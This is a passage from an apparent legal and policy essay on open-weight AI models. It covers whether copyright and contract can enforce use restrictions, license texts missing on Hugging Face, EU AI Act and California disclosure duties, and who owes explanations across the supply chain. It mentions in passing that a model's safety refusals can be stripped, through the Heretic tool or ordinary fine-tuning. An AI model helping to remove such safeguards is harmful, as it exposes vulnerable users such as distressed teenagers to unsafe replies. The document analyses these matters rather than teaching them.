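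A reasonable objection is that courts protect compiled programs, even though hardly anyone can read their ones and zeros either. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, while model weights have no comparable human-written source. Their reply seems right for most of what a model learns, but weaker for behavior that a developer shaped on purpose, such as Llama 2's answers to risky prompts, which Meta's annotators partly wrote. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have some control of this kind but consider it too indirect to make them authors.

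A developer could instead try to claim copyright in something related to the weights. It might point to its training data, but it usually owns little of that data, and collecting whatever is available on the internet involves little creative selection. It could train the model to memorize text it owns and then argue that the weights contain a copy, but this would help the authors who are suing AI companies, because they make the same argument about their books. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but people can usually run the weights with other software.

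A developer would also find it hard to claim ownership of a model's output. Many developers give users whatever rights exist in it, and Google claims none in the output of its Gemma models. Developers therefore depend almost entirely on contract to enforce rules about output, such as Meta's requirement that models trained on Llama's answers have names beginning with "Llama".

Chae and colleagues (2026) also think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but they find no settled precedent. The answer may differ outside the United States. The European Union, for example, grants a separate right in databases that American law lacks, and a developer such as Mistral might try to rely on it.

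### Whether there is a contract

A developer without a copyright can still sue someone for breaking a contract, and a contract is easy to form at the official source. Most American courts hold visitors to a website's terms if the site displays them prominently enough. Henderson and Lemley note that people who download Llama from Meta's official repository must click to accept the license.

But people also upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the terms changed or missing. Suppose the tutoring company's fine-tuner accepted Meta's license, altered the model and posted the result without a license, and the tutoring company then downloaded it. Meta might have a claim against the fine-tuner, but the tutoring company never agreed to Meta's terms, and a contract generally binds only the people who made it. This problem is worse for open weights than for a chatbot, because the developer wants people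 to pass copies on.

The parents are not parties to Meta's license, so by the same principle they would probably have no claim under it, even if the tutoring company clearly breached it. Meta would decide whether to enforce the license.

Courts have sometimes let terms attached to a particular object or piece of software bind whoever holds it next. A license file packaged with a model's weights is somewhat similar, but Henderson and Lemley are skeptical that its terms would bind later holders, because there may be no property to attach them to.

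If Meta did have a contract with the tutoring company and proved a breach, it would have to show its financial loss. Meta gives Llama away, so it would struggle to calculate what it lost from a bad reply to a teenager. A court could order the company to stop using the model, but by then the company might have switched to another one.

### When federal law overrides the contract

State law governs most contracts in the United States, but the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are copyright claims in substance. Courts usually ask whether a claim includes an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

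Courts disagree about whether a person's agreement to a contract is enough to keep copyright law from overriding it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago decided that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain that almost any contract would survive under this reasoning, which many courts have followed.

The federal appeals court in New York took a different approach in 2022, when it rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms of service. Genius couldn't sue for infringement because it didn't own the lyrics. The court rejected the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is the copyright owner's right. A developer that forbids people to train other models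 on output it doesn't own is in much the same position.

Copyright law can defeat a claim about material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left such material free on purpose. If a company could restrict it anyway by posting terms on a website, the limits on copyright would have little effect.

X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts, which X did not own. In May 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, decided that X's claims would create a "private copyright system" in conflict with the one Congress had enacted. He distinguished a deal negotiated between two sophisticated companies from standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. A public license for open weights is more like the standard terms, since nobody who downloads Llama 4 negotiates with Meta.

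Alsup's decision doesn't bind other courts. It still matters for Meta because the Llama licenses are governed by California law, and Henderson and Lemley consider the position of the federal appeals court covering California uncertain.

### Which terms might survive

Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competition the least likely to be enforceable. These bans can be challenged on grounds of preemption, antitrust law, and copyright misuse, a doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner has used to gain a wider monopoly. The leading case on misuse concerned a software license that barred a customer from developing competing products for 99 years.

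Developers have a better chance of enforcing limits on commercial use. These limits are similar to requiring businesses to pay, and courts usually enforce a promise to pay. The same argument might help Mistral and Moonshot enforce their revenue limits. But Judge Alsup counted X's wish for payment against X, so the argument might fail in a court that followed him.

Bans on harmful uses have the best chance of being enforced. A rule against impersonating real people protects their privacy and control over their names, which are both interests separate from copyright. Rules against malicious code or unlicensed professional advice protect public safety. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing a group that used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the purpose of the copying, not the copying itself. Meta's ban on promoting self-harm would probably belong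 in this group too. Even these terms would face a serious challenge if other courts adopted Alsup's approach.

The terms that are easiest to defend against preemption may be the hardest to enforce through a useful lawsuit. A rival that trains a model on the output of a developer's model could take customers from the developer, which would give the developer a loss to claim. But when someone uses a model to harass a neighbor, the neighbor suffers most of the harm, and the developer may have no loss that a court can measure.

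The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. A developer could cite it in support of clause 1h of the Llama 4 policy, on removing safety measures, by describing a model's refusals as a kind of lock. Henderson and Lemley think this argument would fail. Nobody has to break anything to get weights that the developer has published, and refusals are a poor lock because people can remove them by accident during ordinary fine-tuning.

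The two professors have mixed feelings about their conclusion. They are glad that companies can't create legal duties just by posting terms online, but they recognize that some of these terms discourage real harm. They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly.

### Apache 2.0 against Qwen's Usage Policy

Choosing a permissive license weakens a developer's position further. Suppose the tutoring company built its app on Qwen3, and the app writes whole essays for students to hand in. Alibaba's separate Usage Policy forbids this, but Qwen3's Apache 2.0 license allows it.

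Alibaba could hardly sue for copyright infringement, even if copyright protected the weights, because it has already given permission. Chae and colleagues point out that Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants broad rights for any purpose, and that Section 4 lists all the conditions on redistribution. None of those conditions concerns essays. They conclude that the license leaves "no doctrinal room" for use restrictions and often overrides a policy meant to add them.

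The developer's remaining claim is that the company broke a contract by ignoring the Usage Policy. A list of prohibitions binds people only if they have accepted it or the law treats them as having accepted it. A permissive license, by contrast, takes effect without the recipient's agreement because it is a one-sided grant.

Alibaba's policy treats using Qwen as acceptance of its terms. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally skeptical of "browsewrap" terms, which a website links to and which visitors supposedly accept by using the site. Courts usually object that visitors had no fair notice of the terms. Alibaba's position is weaker than an ordinary browsewrap site's, because neither Qwen's model cards nor its licenses mention the policy.

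The answer might change if the tutoring company knew about the policy, perhaps because its lawyer found it on Alibaba's website and emailed it to the staff. Alibaba could then show notice, but it would still have to explain why the company had given up rights that Apache 2.0 had already granted. It isn't obvious what the company would have received in return.

Muse Glimmer's model card links to a Usage Policy. This helps with notice, since people are more likely to see Meta's rules, but the rules still conflict with Apache 2.0.

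If the company used Qwen through Alibaba's cloud service, Alibaba could enforce its terms much more easily. The company would presumably accept those terms when it opened an account, and Alibaba could suspend the account without going to court.

### Missing license texts

Even models labeled with a permissive license often lack the license text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 Hugging Face models labeled with one of three permissive licenses (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause), using data collected in August 2025. Only 171 models (4.2%) included the full license text, and only 132 included both the text and a copyright notice.

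Of the GitHub applications that used these models and had permissive licenses themselves, 91.9% included their own license text. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the gap between GitHub and Hugging Face may be due to the design of the two sites. GitHub projects usually have a license file at the top level, while Hugging Face asks for a license name in the model card's metadata, so a developer can enter "apache-2.0" without adding the license text.

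The study covers a narrow part of Hugging Face because it included only models that listed their training data and appeared in a working application. Most models on the platform don't list their training data. The search also missed some license texts in unusual places, but it found 93.6% of what full scans found, so the missed files can't account for a gap this large.

The gap's legal effect is less clear. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, warn that without the text and notices a user may fall outside the license and, under ordinary copyright, have no permission to copy. That would be a serious problem if copyright protected weights. If Henderson and Lemley are right that it probably doesn't, a missing license matters much less, because users may not have needed permission. A developer that labeled its own model "apache-2.0" would also look unreasonable if it sued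 someone for believing the label.

For use restrictions, the missing text hurts the developer more than the user, because a policy that depends on a license can hardly bind people who receive neither. The study didn't examine models with restrictive licenses, so it can't show how often the Llama or RAIL terms are missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the problem of someone modifying a model under a RAIL license and releasing the result under a license without the required restrictions. It also notes that some repositories give a license's name but not its version, which leaves the terms ambiguous.

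Meta's Llama 4 license requires every distributed copy to include a text file called "Notice", with a sentence identifying the license. Anyone who reads the file learns that terms exist, but the required sentence doesn't mention the acceptable use policy. To find the policy, the reader would have to find the license and follow its reference.

### Who can find out about a breach

A developer can't see what people ask a model on their own computers, so it can't act on a breach there unless it learns of it some other way. Meta learned of the reported Chinese military use of Llama because the researchers had published a paper about it, but someone who uses a model to write scam emails is unlikely to disclose it. Chae and colleagues add that developers often have no practical way to stop or correct misuse either.

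Downstream companies see more of how a model is used than its developer does, but the terms give them little reason to check. Meta requires Llama 4 licensees to pass on its terms, but not to monitor whoever receives the model next. A fine-tuner can therefore publish its model with the right documents and never check who downloads it. If it did check, it might find breaches that it would then be expected to act on.

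A host is better placed to enforce a developer's terms because it runs the model itself, but it may offer models from a dozen developers. The request for an essay would breach Alibaba's policy, while the MIT license on DeepSeek V4 contains no rule about essays. A host that enforced each developer's rules would have to treat identical requests differently depending on which model the customer had picked. It is much simpler to apply its own rules to everyone or, as Databricks does, leave customers to comply with each developer's terms.

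A company that hosts an open-weight model can set stricter rules than the developer's terms, and it can enforce them more easily. It has a direct agreement with each customer and can close accounts, so it doesn't need to settle whether anyone owns the weights. But its rules reflect its own judgment about acceptable use, which may differ from the developer's.

Platforms such as Hugging Face can also limit access to models that people have trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, which cites the International AI Safety Report. This is probably the most practical form of enforcement for open weights, since a platform can remove a file without proving a breach of contract. Removal makes the file harder to find, but existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere.

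*Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats access to the weights as a more pressing concern for governance than the wording of the license, because license terms on open weights are often hard to enforce. That seems right for someone determined to misuse a model, but it is less convincing for an ordinary business, which might follow a rule if it knew about it.

### What developers have done so far

Developers have mostly tried to control copies of their models, not particular uses. In March 2023 Meta sent DMCA takedown notices over the distribution of unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. The notices' validity depended on Meta having a copyright in the weights.

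As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term. People had, for example, used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its license terms would almost certainly prohibit, but no developer had sued them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images. That case relied on California's unfair competition law and did not need the developer's license.

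Since then, there seems to be no public record of a developer suing over a use restriction on open weights or formally terminating someone's license for a forbidden use. Developers may have sent letters or reached settlements privately.

The closest recent case to enforcement is a legal notice from Meta to the Heretic Free Software Project, which makes a tool for removing a model's refusals. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's announcement on Reddit, a company representing Meta emailed the notice. The project then removed its altered versions of Llama from every repository it controlled.

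Removing refusals looks like a clear breach of clause 1h, or of similar terms in some of Meta's other policies. But Techyon's summary doesn't identify the term Meta relied on, and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* presents the matter as intellectual property protection. So it is unclear whether Meta was enforcing a use restriction. Both accounts are probably based on the same announcement, which was not neutral about Meta.

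The notice quickly got the files removed from the project's repositories, without a judge deciding whether Meta had any right to demand the removal. It did not remove the copies that people had already downloaded to their computers. Techyon reports that the project set up a mirror of its code in Germany and began work on keeping its models available without relying on any one provider.

Developers rarely sue over their terms, and cost alone doesn't explain this, because some of them are among the richest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that a lawsuit could backfire. Many developers trained their models on text collected from other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms. A developer that sued over its own terms and won might strengthen the website owners' claims against it. If it lost, everyone would see that its terms were weak, whereas not suing preserves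 whatever deterrent effect they have.

### Whether people comply anyway

Terms can matter even if no court enforces them. A company's lawyers have to advise it before anyone knows how a court would rule, and complying may be easy. If the electric company in Burlington can choose between Llama and an equally good model that doesn't prohibit work on the grid, its lawyers will probably recommend the other model. Klyman thinks this kind of caution may lead some developers to publish no use policy.

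There is less evidence that people comply in general. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether applications kept the copyright notice of a model that had supplied one properly. This is among the easiest conditions in any license, since it only requires copying text, and nobody objects to it on principle. Of 2,104 links between such a model and an application using it, the application kept the notice in only 121, or 5.75%. These were public projects on GitHub, many of them presumably without a legal department, so large companies may do better.

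The same researchers found that only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, including Google and Microsoft, had both a license text and a copyright notice. An organization that releases its own model under Apache 2.0 doesn't break the license by leaving out the text, because the conditions apply to those it licenses the model to. The researchers take the figure as a sign that even organizations with lawyers don't comply, but it is better evidence that these organizations pay little attention to the documents they expect others to follow.

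Terms also affect what people consider acceptable. Henderson and Lemley describe machine learning researchers who call it "stealing" to train a model on another model's output, although the law probably allows it in many cases. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained a model on output from GPT-4. Google denied having used such data. Many other researchers ignored GPT-4's terms and published models and datasets built from its answers.

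The image-generation company Midjourney once warned in its terms that it would "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Some researchers who were testing whether such models reproduced copyrighted pictures worried that the warning would scare people away from this work, and Midjourney removed it after researchers complained. An unenforced term can discourage useful research as well as misuse, and the people most likely to obey it are often careful people who were unlikely to do much harm.

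## What does the law require developers and deployers to disclose?

The parents can't learn from the license or the use policy why the app answered as it did, but a law might require one of the companies to explain. The European Union, several American states and China all require AI companies to disclose information about their models or services. Most of these duties concern rules or risks. A developer discloses a rule when it publishes a ban on promoting self-harm, and a risk when it reports how often its model fails a test on the subject. Neither disclosure explains to the parents why the developer chose that rule or accepted that failure rate.

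The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. It uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. For an open-weight model, the provider is normally the developer, wherever it is based. A company that builds a product on the model can be the provider of that product, which the Act calls an AI system.

### What Article 53 requires

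Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding but explain how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models with one billion parameters typically take about that many operations to train, so Article 53 covers many models far smaller than Llama 4.

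The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the article as of July 2026, lists four duties for model providers. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare separate documentation for companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

*Annex XI* of the Act, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists what the regulators' file must contain, including the license, the applicable acceptable use policies and the tasks the model is meant to perform. The provider must also describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what it designed the model to optimize for. This is the closest Article 53 and its annexes come to requiring a developer to explain a model's behavior.

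A decision to train a model to console people rather than refuse to talk to them could reasonably count as a key design choice. But a developer could also fill this entry with its reasons for choosing an architecture or a training method, and the annex lets providers adapt the file to the model's size and risk. The annex requires only the use policy itself, not the reasons for it. Meta, for example, would have to provide its ban on using its models to operate heavy machinery but would not have to explain it.

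Regulators see this file only if they ask for it, and they must keep it confidential. Companies that build on the model receive less. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what their documentation covers, including the use policies, the license and information about the training data. The list does not include the design rationale or what the model is optimized for.

Article 53 requires this documentation to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that knew its model often mishandled messages from distressed teenagers would arguably have to tell the tutoring company, but it would not have to explain the training decisions behind the problem.

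These duties began on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give models that were already on the EU market by then, which would include Qwen3, until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on August 24.

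A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a form for recording the documentation. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission expects a developer that doesn't follow the Code to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. This duty to explain covers compliance with the law, and the developer need not explain why its own rules are good.

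### Which licenses qualify for the open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts some open models from both sets of documentation. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source license that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

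Article 53 therefore does not require the developer of an exempt model to send anyone its acceptable use policy or to write down the reasons for its design choices. The usage information it publishes must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what companies need to integrate it. The EU says it exempts such models because they are already transparent. The weights are, but they don't show why a developer made its model refuse a request.

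The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must document their test results and, where applicable, how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The largest open-weight models may well fall into this category, whatever their license.

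In its guidelines, the European Commission gives examples of license terms that forfeit the exemption:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- a requirement for additional licensing above a certain number of users
- a requirement for separate commercial licenses for specific uses

The Commission also rules out charging for access to the model, including arrangements where academics use it free and businesses pay. Optional paid services are acceptable as long as the model remains free to use without them.

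By these standards Llama 4 does not qualify, because Meta requires the largest companies to request a separate license. Mistral's research license also fails, as does its modified MIT license, which requires companies above the revenue limit to pay. The "limited commercial terms" of Muse Spark Open probably disqualify it too. Plain Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses meet the license condition, so Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 could be exempt if they don't present systemic risk.

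The Commission is more lenient toward restrictions meant to prevent harm. A license must generally permit use for any purpose, but the Commission accepts specific safety terms for applications that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups. This position is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition and hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of the guidelines, where the Commission accepts only restrictions about attribution and sharing the model on similar terms.

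The proportionality test gives developers an indirect incentive to have reasons for the uses they prohibit. The developer of an error-prone translation system could justify a prohibition by pointing to the system's error rate. A developer that copied a long list of prohibitions from another company would have more trouble justifying it. But developers only need such an argument if the Commission questions their exemption. If the argument succeeds, the developer keeps the exemption and doesn't have to document the rationale for the model's design.

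Alibaba's separate Usage Policy could endanger the exemption if it counts as part of the terms on which Alibaba offers Qwen3. Its bans on ghostwriting and sexually explicit content would be hard to defend as responses to a significant risk to public safety. Alibaba could best respond that Apache 2.0 is the whole license, but that would concede that people who download the weights are free to ignore the policy.

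### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently pass this threshold. A company that becomes a provider this way only has to document the modification and the data used for it.

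Suppose a tutoring company in Dublin downloads a language model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It fine-tunes the model with 1% of that amount, or 5 × 10²², and offers the result as a homework app under its own name. (Training on a few thousand lesson transcripts would take far less.) A third of the original computation is about 1.7 × 10²⁴, more than thirty times what the company used, so it does not become the provider of a model. The parties then have these duties:

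- **The developer, without the exemption,** keeps the Annex XI file for the AI Office and national authorities, and gives the tutoring company the Annex XII documentation. It has a copyright policy and publishes a training summary.
- **The developer, with the exemption,** needs only the copyright policy and the public training summary, having already published the weights and the information about architecture and usage.
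- **The repository** where the developer uploaded the model owes no documentation under Article 53, because the Commission treats the developer as the provider.
- **The tutoring company** owes no documentation about the model. As the likely provider of the app, it must make sure students know they are dealing with an AI. It would have to document the app for regulators only if the app counted as high-risk.

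Nobody on this list has to record how fine-tuning changed the model's answers. Yet fine-tuning on harmless lesson transcripts could weaken the model's safety training, as fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did with Llama 2. The amount of computation used for fine-tuning may be a fair guide to whether a model has gained new abilities, but not to whether it still responds safely to a distressed teenager.

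The result could also change if the company doesn't know how much computation the developer used and can't estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a fixed threshold, which for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Dublin company used more than that, so the same fine-tuning would make it a provider. The regulators' file includes training computation, but the minimum list for downstream companies doesn't. A fine-tuner could therefore take on extra duties because the developer hadn't published the figure.

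Meta's license for the multimodal Llama 4 models excludes Europeans. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, including for products built on its model, a company that brings such a product to the EU also becomes the model's provider. But Meta lets people in the EU use products that others have built on Llama 4, so its exclusion probably isn't complete enough to shift the provider's duty to those companies.

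### What deployers must disclose, and what the EU postponed

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that grade students or decide who gets public benefits. An app that only answers homework questions probably isn't high-risk. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

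The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and public benefits. The postponed chapter contains the main duties of deployers, who must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and report the results to the authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

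The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the Omnibus did not postpone the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and tell people when a system analyzes their emotions. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

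Article 50 therefore requires more of a tutoring company than clause 3e of Meta's Llama 4 policy, which requires no notice. In the EU, an app that presented itself as a teacher called Anna would have to disclose that it is an AI, even if no student asked. The notice does not tell students what rules the model follows or why.

### American state laws and China's rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them. As Chae and colleagues note, it mainly applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Most open-weight models are too small for SB 53 to cover, almost certainly including 30-billion-parameter models such as Muse Glimmer.

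SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which would include an acceptable use policy. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish the safety framework it follows and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a bad reply to one teenager falls far outside the definition.

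Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements, also from the start of 2027, and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Meta exceeds the revenue threshold, so these laws could apply to its largest open-weight models. None of them would require the tutoring company to publish a framework.

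China's rules for public AI services focus more on control than on disclosure. Klyman explains that the Interim Measures of July 2023 require providers to act against users' illegal activities, for instance by warning users or suspending their service. Klyman adds that guidance from February 2024 lists 31 safety risks that developers must prohibit. Regulators can also require a provider to explain its training data and the rules for labeling it, but that explanation goes to the state.

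### Whether any law requires a reason

The table separates the main disclosure duties under the AI Act and California's law into rules, risks and reasons.

| Duty | Rules | Risks | Reasons | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI file | Use policies and license | Test results, in more detail for models with systemic risk | Rationale for key design choices | Regulators, on request and in confidence |
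| AI Act, Annex XII documentation | Use policies and license | Capabilities and limitations | None | Companies that build on the model |
| AI Act, training summary | None | None | None | The public |
| AI Act, Article 50 notices | None; a notice that AI is involved | None | None | Users and other people affected |
| AI Act, deployers' duties for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | None | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights, for some deployers | None | Regulators |
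| SB 53, report on a new model | Restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, from large developers | None | The public |
| SB 53, safety framework | The developer's own safety procedures | How it assesses catastrophic risks | Justification for material changes | The public |

None of these duties requires a company to tell the public why its use policy contains a particular ban, or why its model answers a particular kind of message the way it does. Annex XI comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model's behavior, but that explanation goes to regulators, and an exempt developer doesn't have to write it.

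SB 53 requires a public justification in one situation, when a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework. The developer must then publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. A developer that never revises its framework does not have to publish a justification. The framework concerns how the company manages catastrophic risks and need not cover how the model should talk to people.

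Under Article 86 of the AI Act, if a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused housing support on the basis of an AI assessment might use this right. It probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It wouldn't help the parents anyway, because the homework app answered a message and made no such decision about their child.

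The parents could complain to the AI Office if they lived in Dublin. According to 高, anyone can report a suspected breach that falls within the office's exclusive authority, and companies that build on a model can complain about missing documentation through a separate channel. Meta's license gives the parents less recourse, since only Meta can enforce it. The AI Office might then request the developer's file and read the rationale in it, but it could not share the file with the parents.

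The AI Act entitles companies to fuller explanations. A developer can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, despite the amount of computation used to train it. The European Commission must hear the developer before rejecting the argument and must include its reasons in the decision.

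## Who owes reasons when several parties shaped the behavior?

No law requires any of the companies behind the tutoring app to tell the parents why it answered a message about a rope with a list of shops. One of the companies might still owe them an explanation on moral grounds. The tutoring company provided the app their child used, and Meta trained the model. Perhaps each company should explain its own part. Some supporters of open weights would instead defend the arrangement, arguing that anyone can change the model, so no single company decides how it must behave.

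### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible for it. Thompson thought it unfair to blame whoever is at the top regardless of what that person knew. He also objected to blaming only the organization as a whole, because then no individual has to answer. He wanted people to answer for what they had personally contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excused them.

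*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, reports that Thompson proposed creating additional bodies to oversee the work and giving conflicting responsibilities to different people or organizations. Within one company, for example, the person who judges whether a product is safe should not also have to meet the launch date. This is harder to arrange for an open-weight model because the developer, fine-tuner, host and deployer have no common superior. Partnership on AI notes that one company can hold several of these roles for a closed model, which may simplify accountability but also centralizes control.

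The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996 and added three more obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim the rights of owners while disclaiming liability. The Llama 4 license fits the last description well, since Meta disclaims liability for the model but still tells licensees how to name the models they build from it.

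For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they usually thought somebody else should deal with it, almost always at another point in the supply chain.

One engineer assembled demonstration machine translation systems from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because he hadn't built it. He also didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to know about the problem. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he took to be fact, not making an excuse.

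They trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. Modularity makes large projects possible, but engineers also learn from it to ignore whatever is outside their own part, including the people who might be harmed.

The interviews predate ChatGPT, and the researchers found some participants through existing contacts, so the study can't show how common the attitude is now. But open-weight models pass from company to company in much the same way. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) says that people seeking redress as a result face a "nobody's fault" environment, where each company can plausibly blame another.

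*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further, listing nine conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved. Its examples include supply chains and the relationships between providers, deployers and users. "Cannot" seems too strong for open-weight models. For instance, the parents may be unable to trace the app's reply because the fine-tuner never repeated the developer's safety tests, but the fine-tuner could have repeated them and kept the results.

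### Whether a private company owes anyone an explanation

Even if the parents could trace the reply to one company, they would still need an argument that it owes them its reasons. The philosopher Seth Lazar offers one in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return.

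Lazar thinks that people with power must use it for good purposes, follow proper procedures, and have the right to exercise it. A wise and kind dictator fails this test despite governing well. When someone uses power to govern, by setting and enforcing an institution's rules, other people need to be able to check that these requirements are met, and they can't do that without an explanation.

Lazar therefore thinks that those who govern owe explanations, mainly to the political community but also to the individuals a decision affects. They needn't explain every decision in advance, but they must be able to do so on request. He applies this to private companies as well as governments. His examples include social media companies, which police what people can post, and OpenAI, whose GPT-4 refused some prompts on grounds he considered entirely opaque.

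A small tutoring company probably doesn't govern anyone. Its customers can cancel, and Lazar accepts that his requirements are looser when the stakes are low. His argument fits a city's benefits chatbot better, since residents can't take their claim for rent support to a competitor. It may also fit a developer whose model thousands of companies use.

The parents have a simpler claim on the tutoring company. They let their child use its product, and they need to know what went wrong to decide whether to let the child continue. Explaining this to them is an ordinary duty to customers and doesn't depend on a theory of political power. It is also a narrower duty, because the company would owe the explanation to the family and not to the public.

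### Asking the deployer

The parents would naturally turn to the tutoring company first, and it has good reason to answer. It chose the model, knew that teenagers would use the app, and wrote the instruction to stick to practical questions. It could also quickly change the app. Alibaba similarly places responsibility for Qwen on those who deploy it.

Widder and Nafus found that practitioners saw their control increase as software came closer to a particular use. A technical lead at a company that builds virtual reality services for the defense industry told them that the company vetted its customers. He was also confident that nobody would accidentally use the app for something quite different. A researcher who publishes a general method for training models can't vet the people who use it or be as confident about what they will use it for.

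However, the tutoring company may not know why the model behaves as it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business using an AI system can be unaware of risks that others have built into it. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely to protect commercial secrets. They may not realize they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from several suppliers' work combined and appear only when the system is in use.

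It also seems unfair to blame the deployer for choices it had no say in. Klyman points out that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use of their models. An acceptable use policy then makes users and deployers responsible for staying within those limits, but doesn't explain how the developer trained the model or why.

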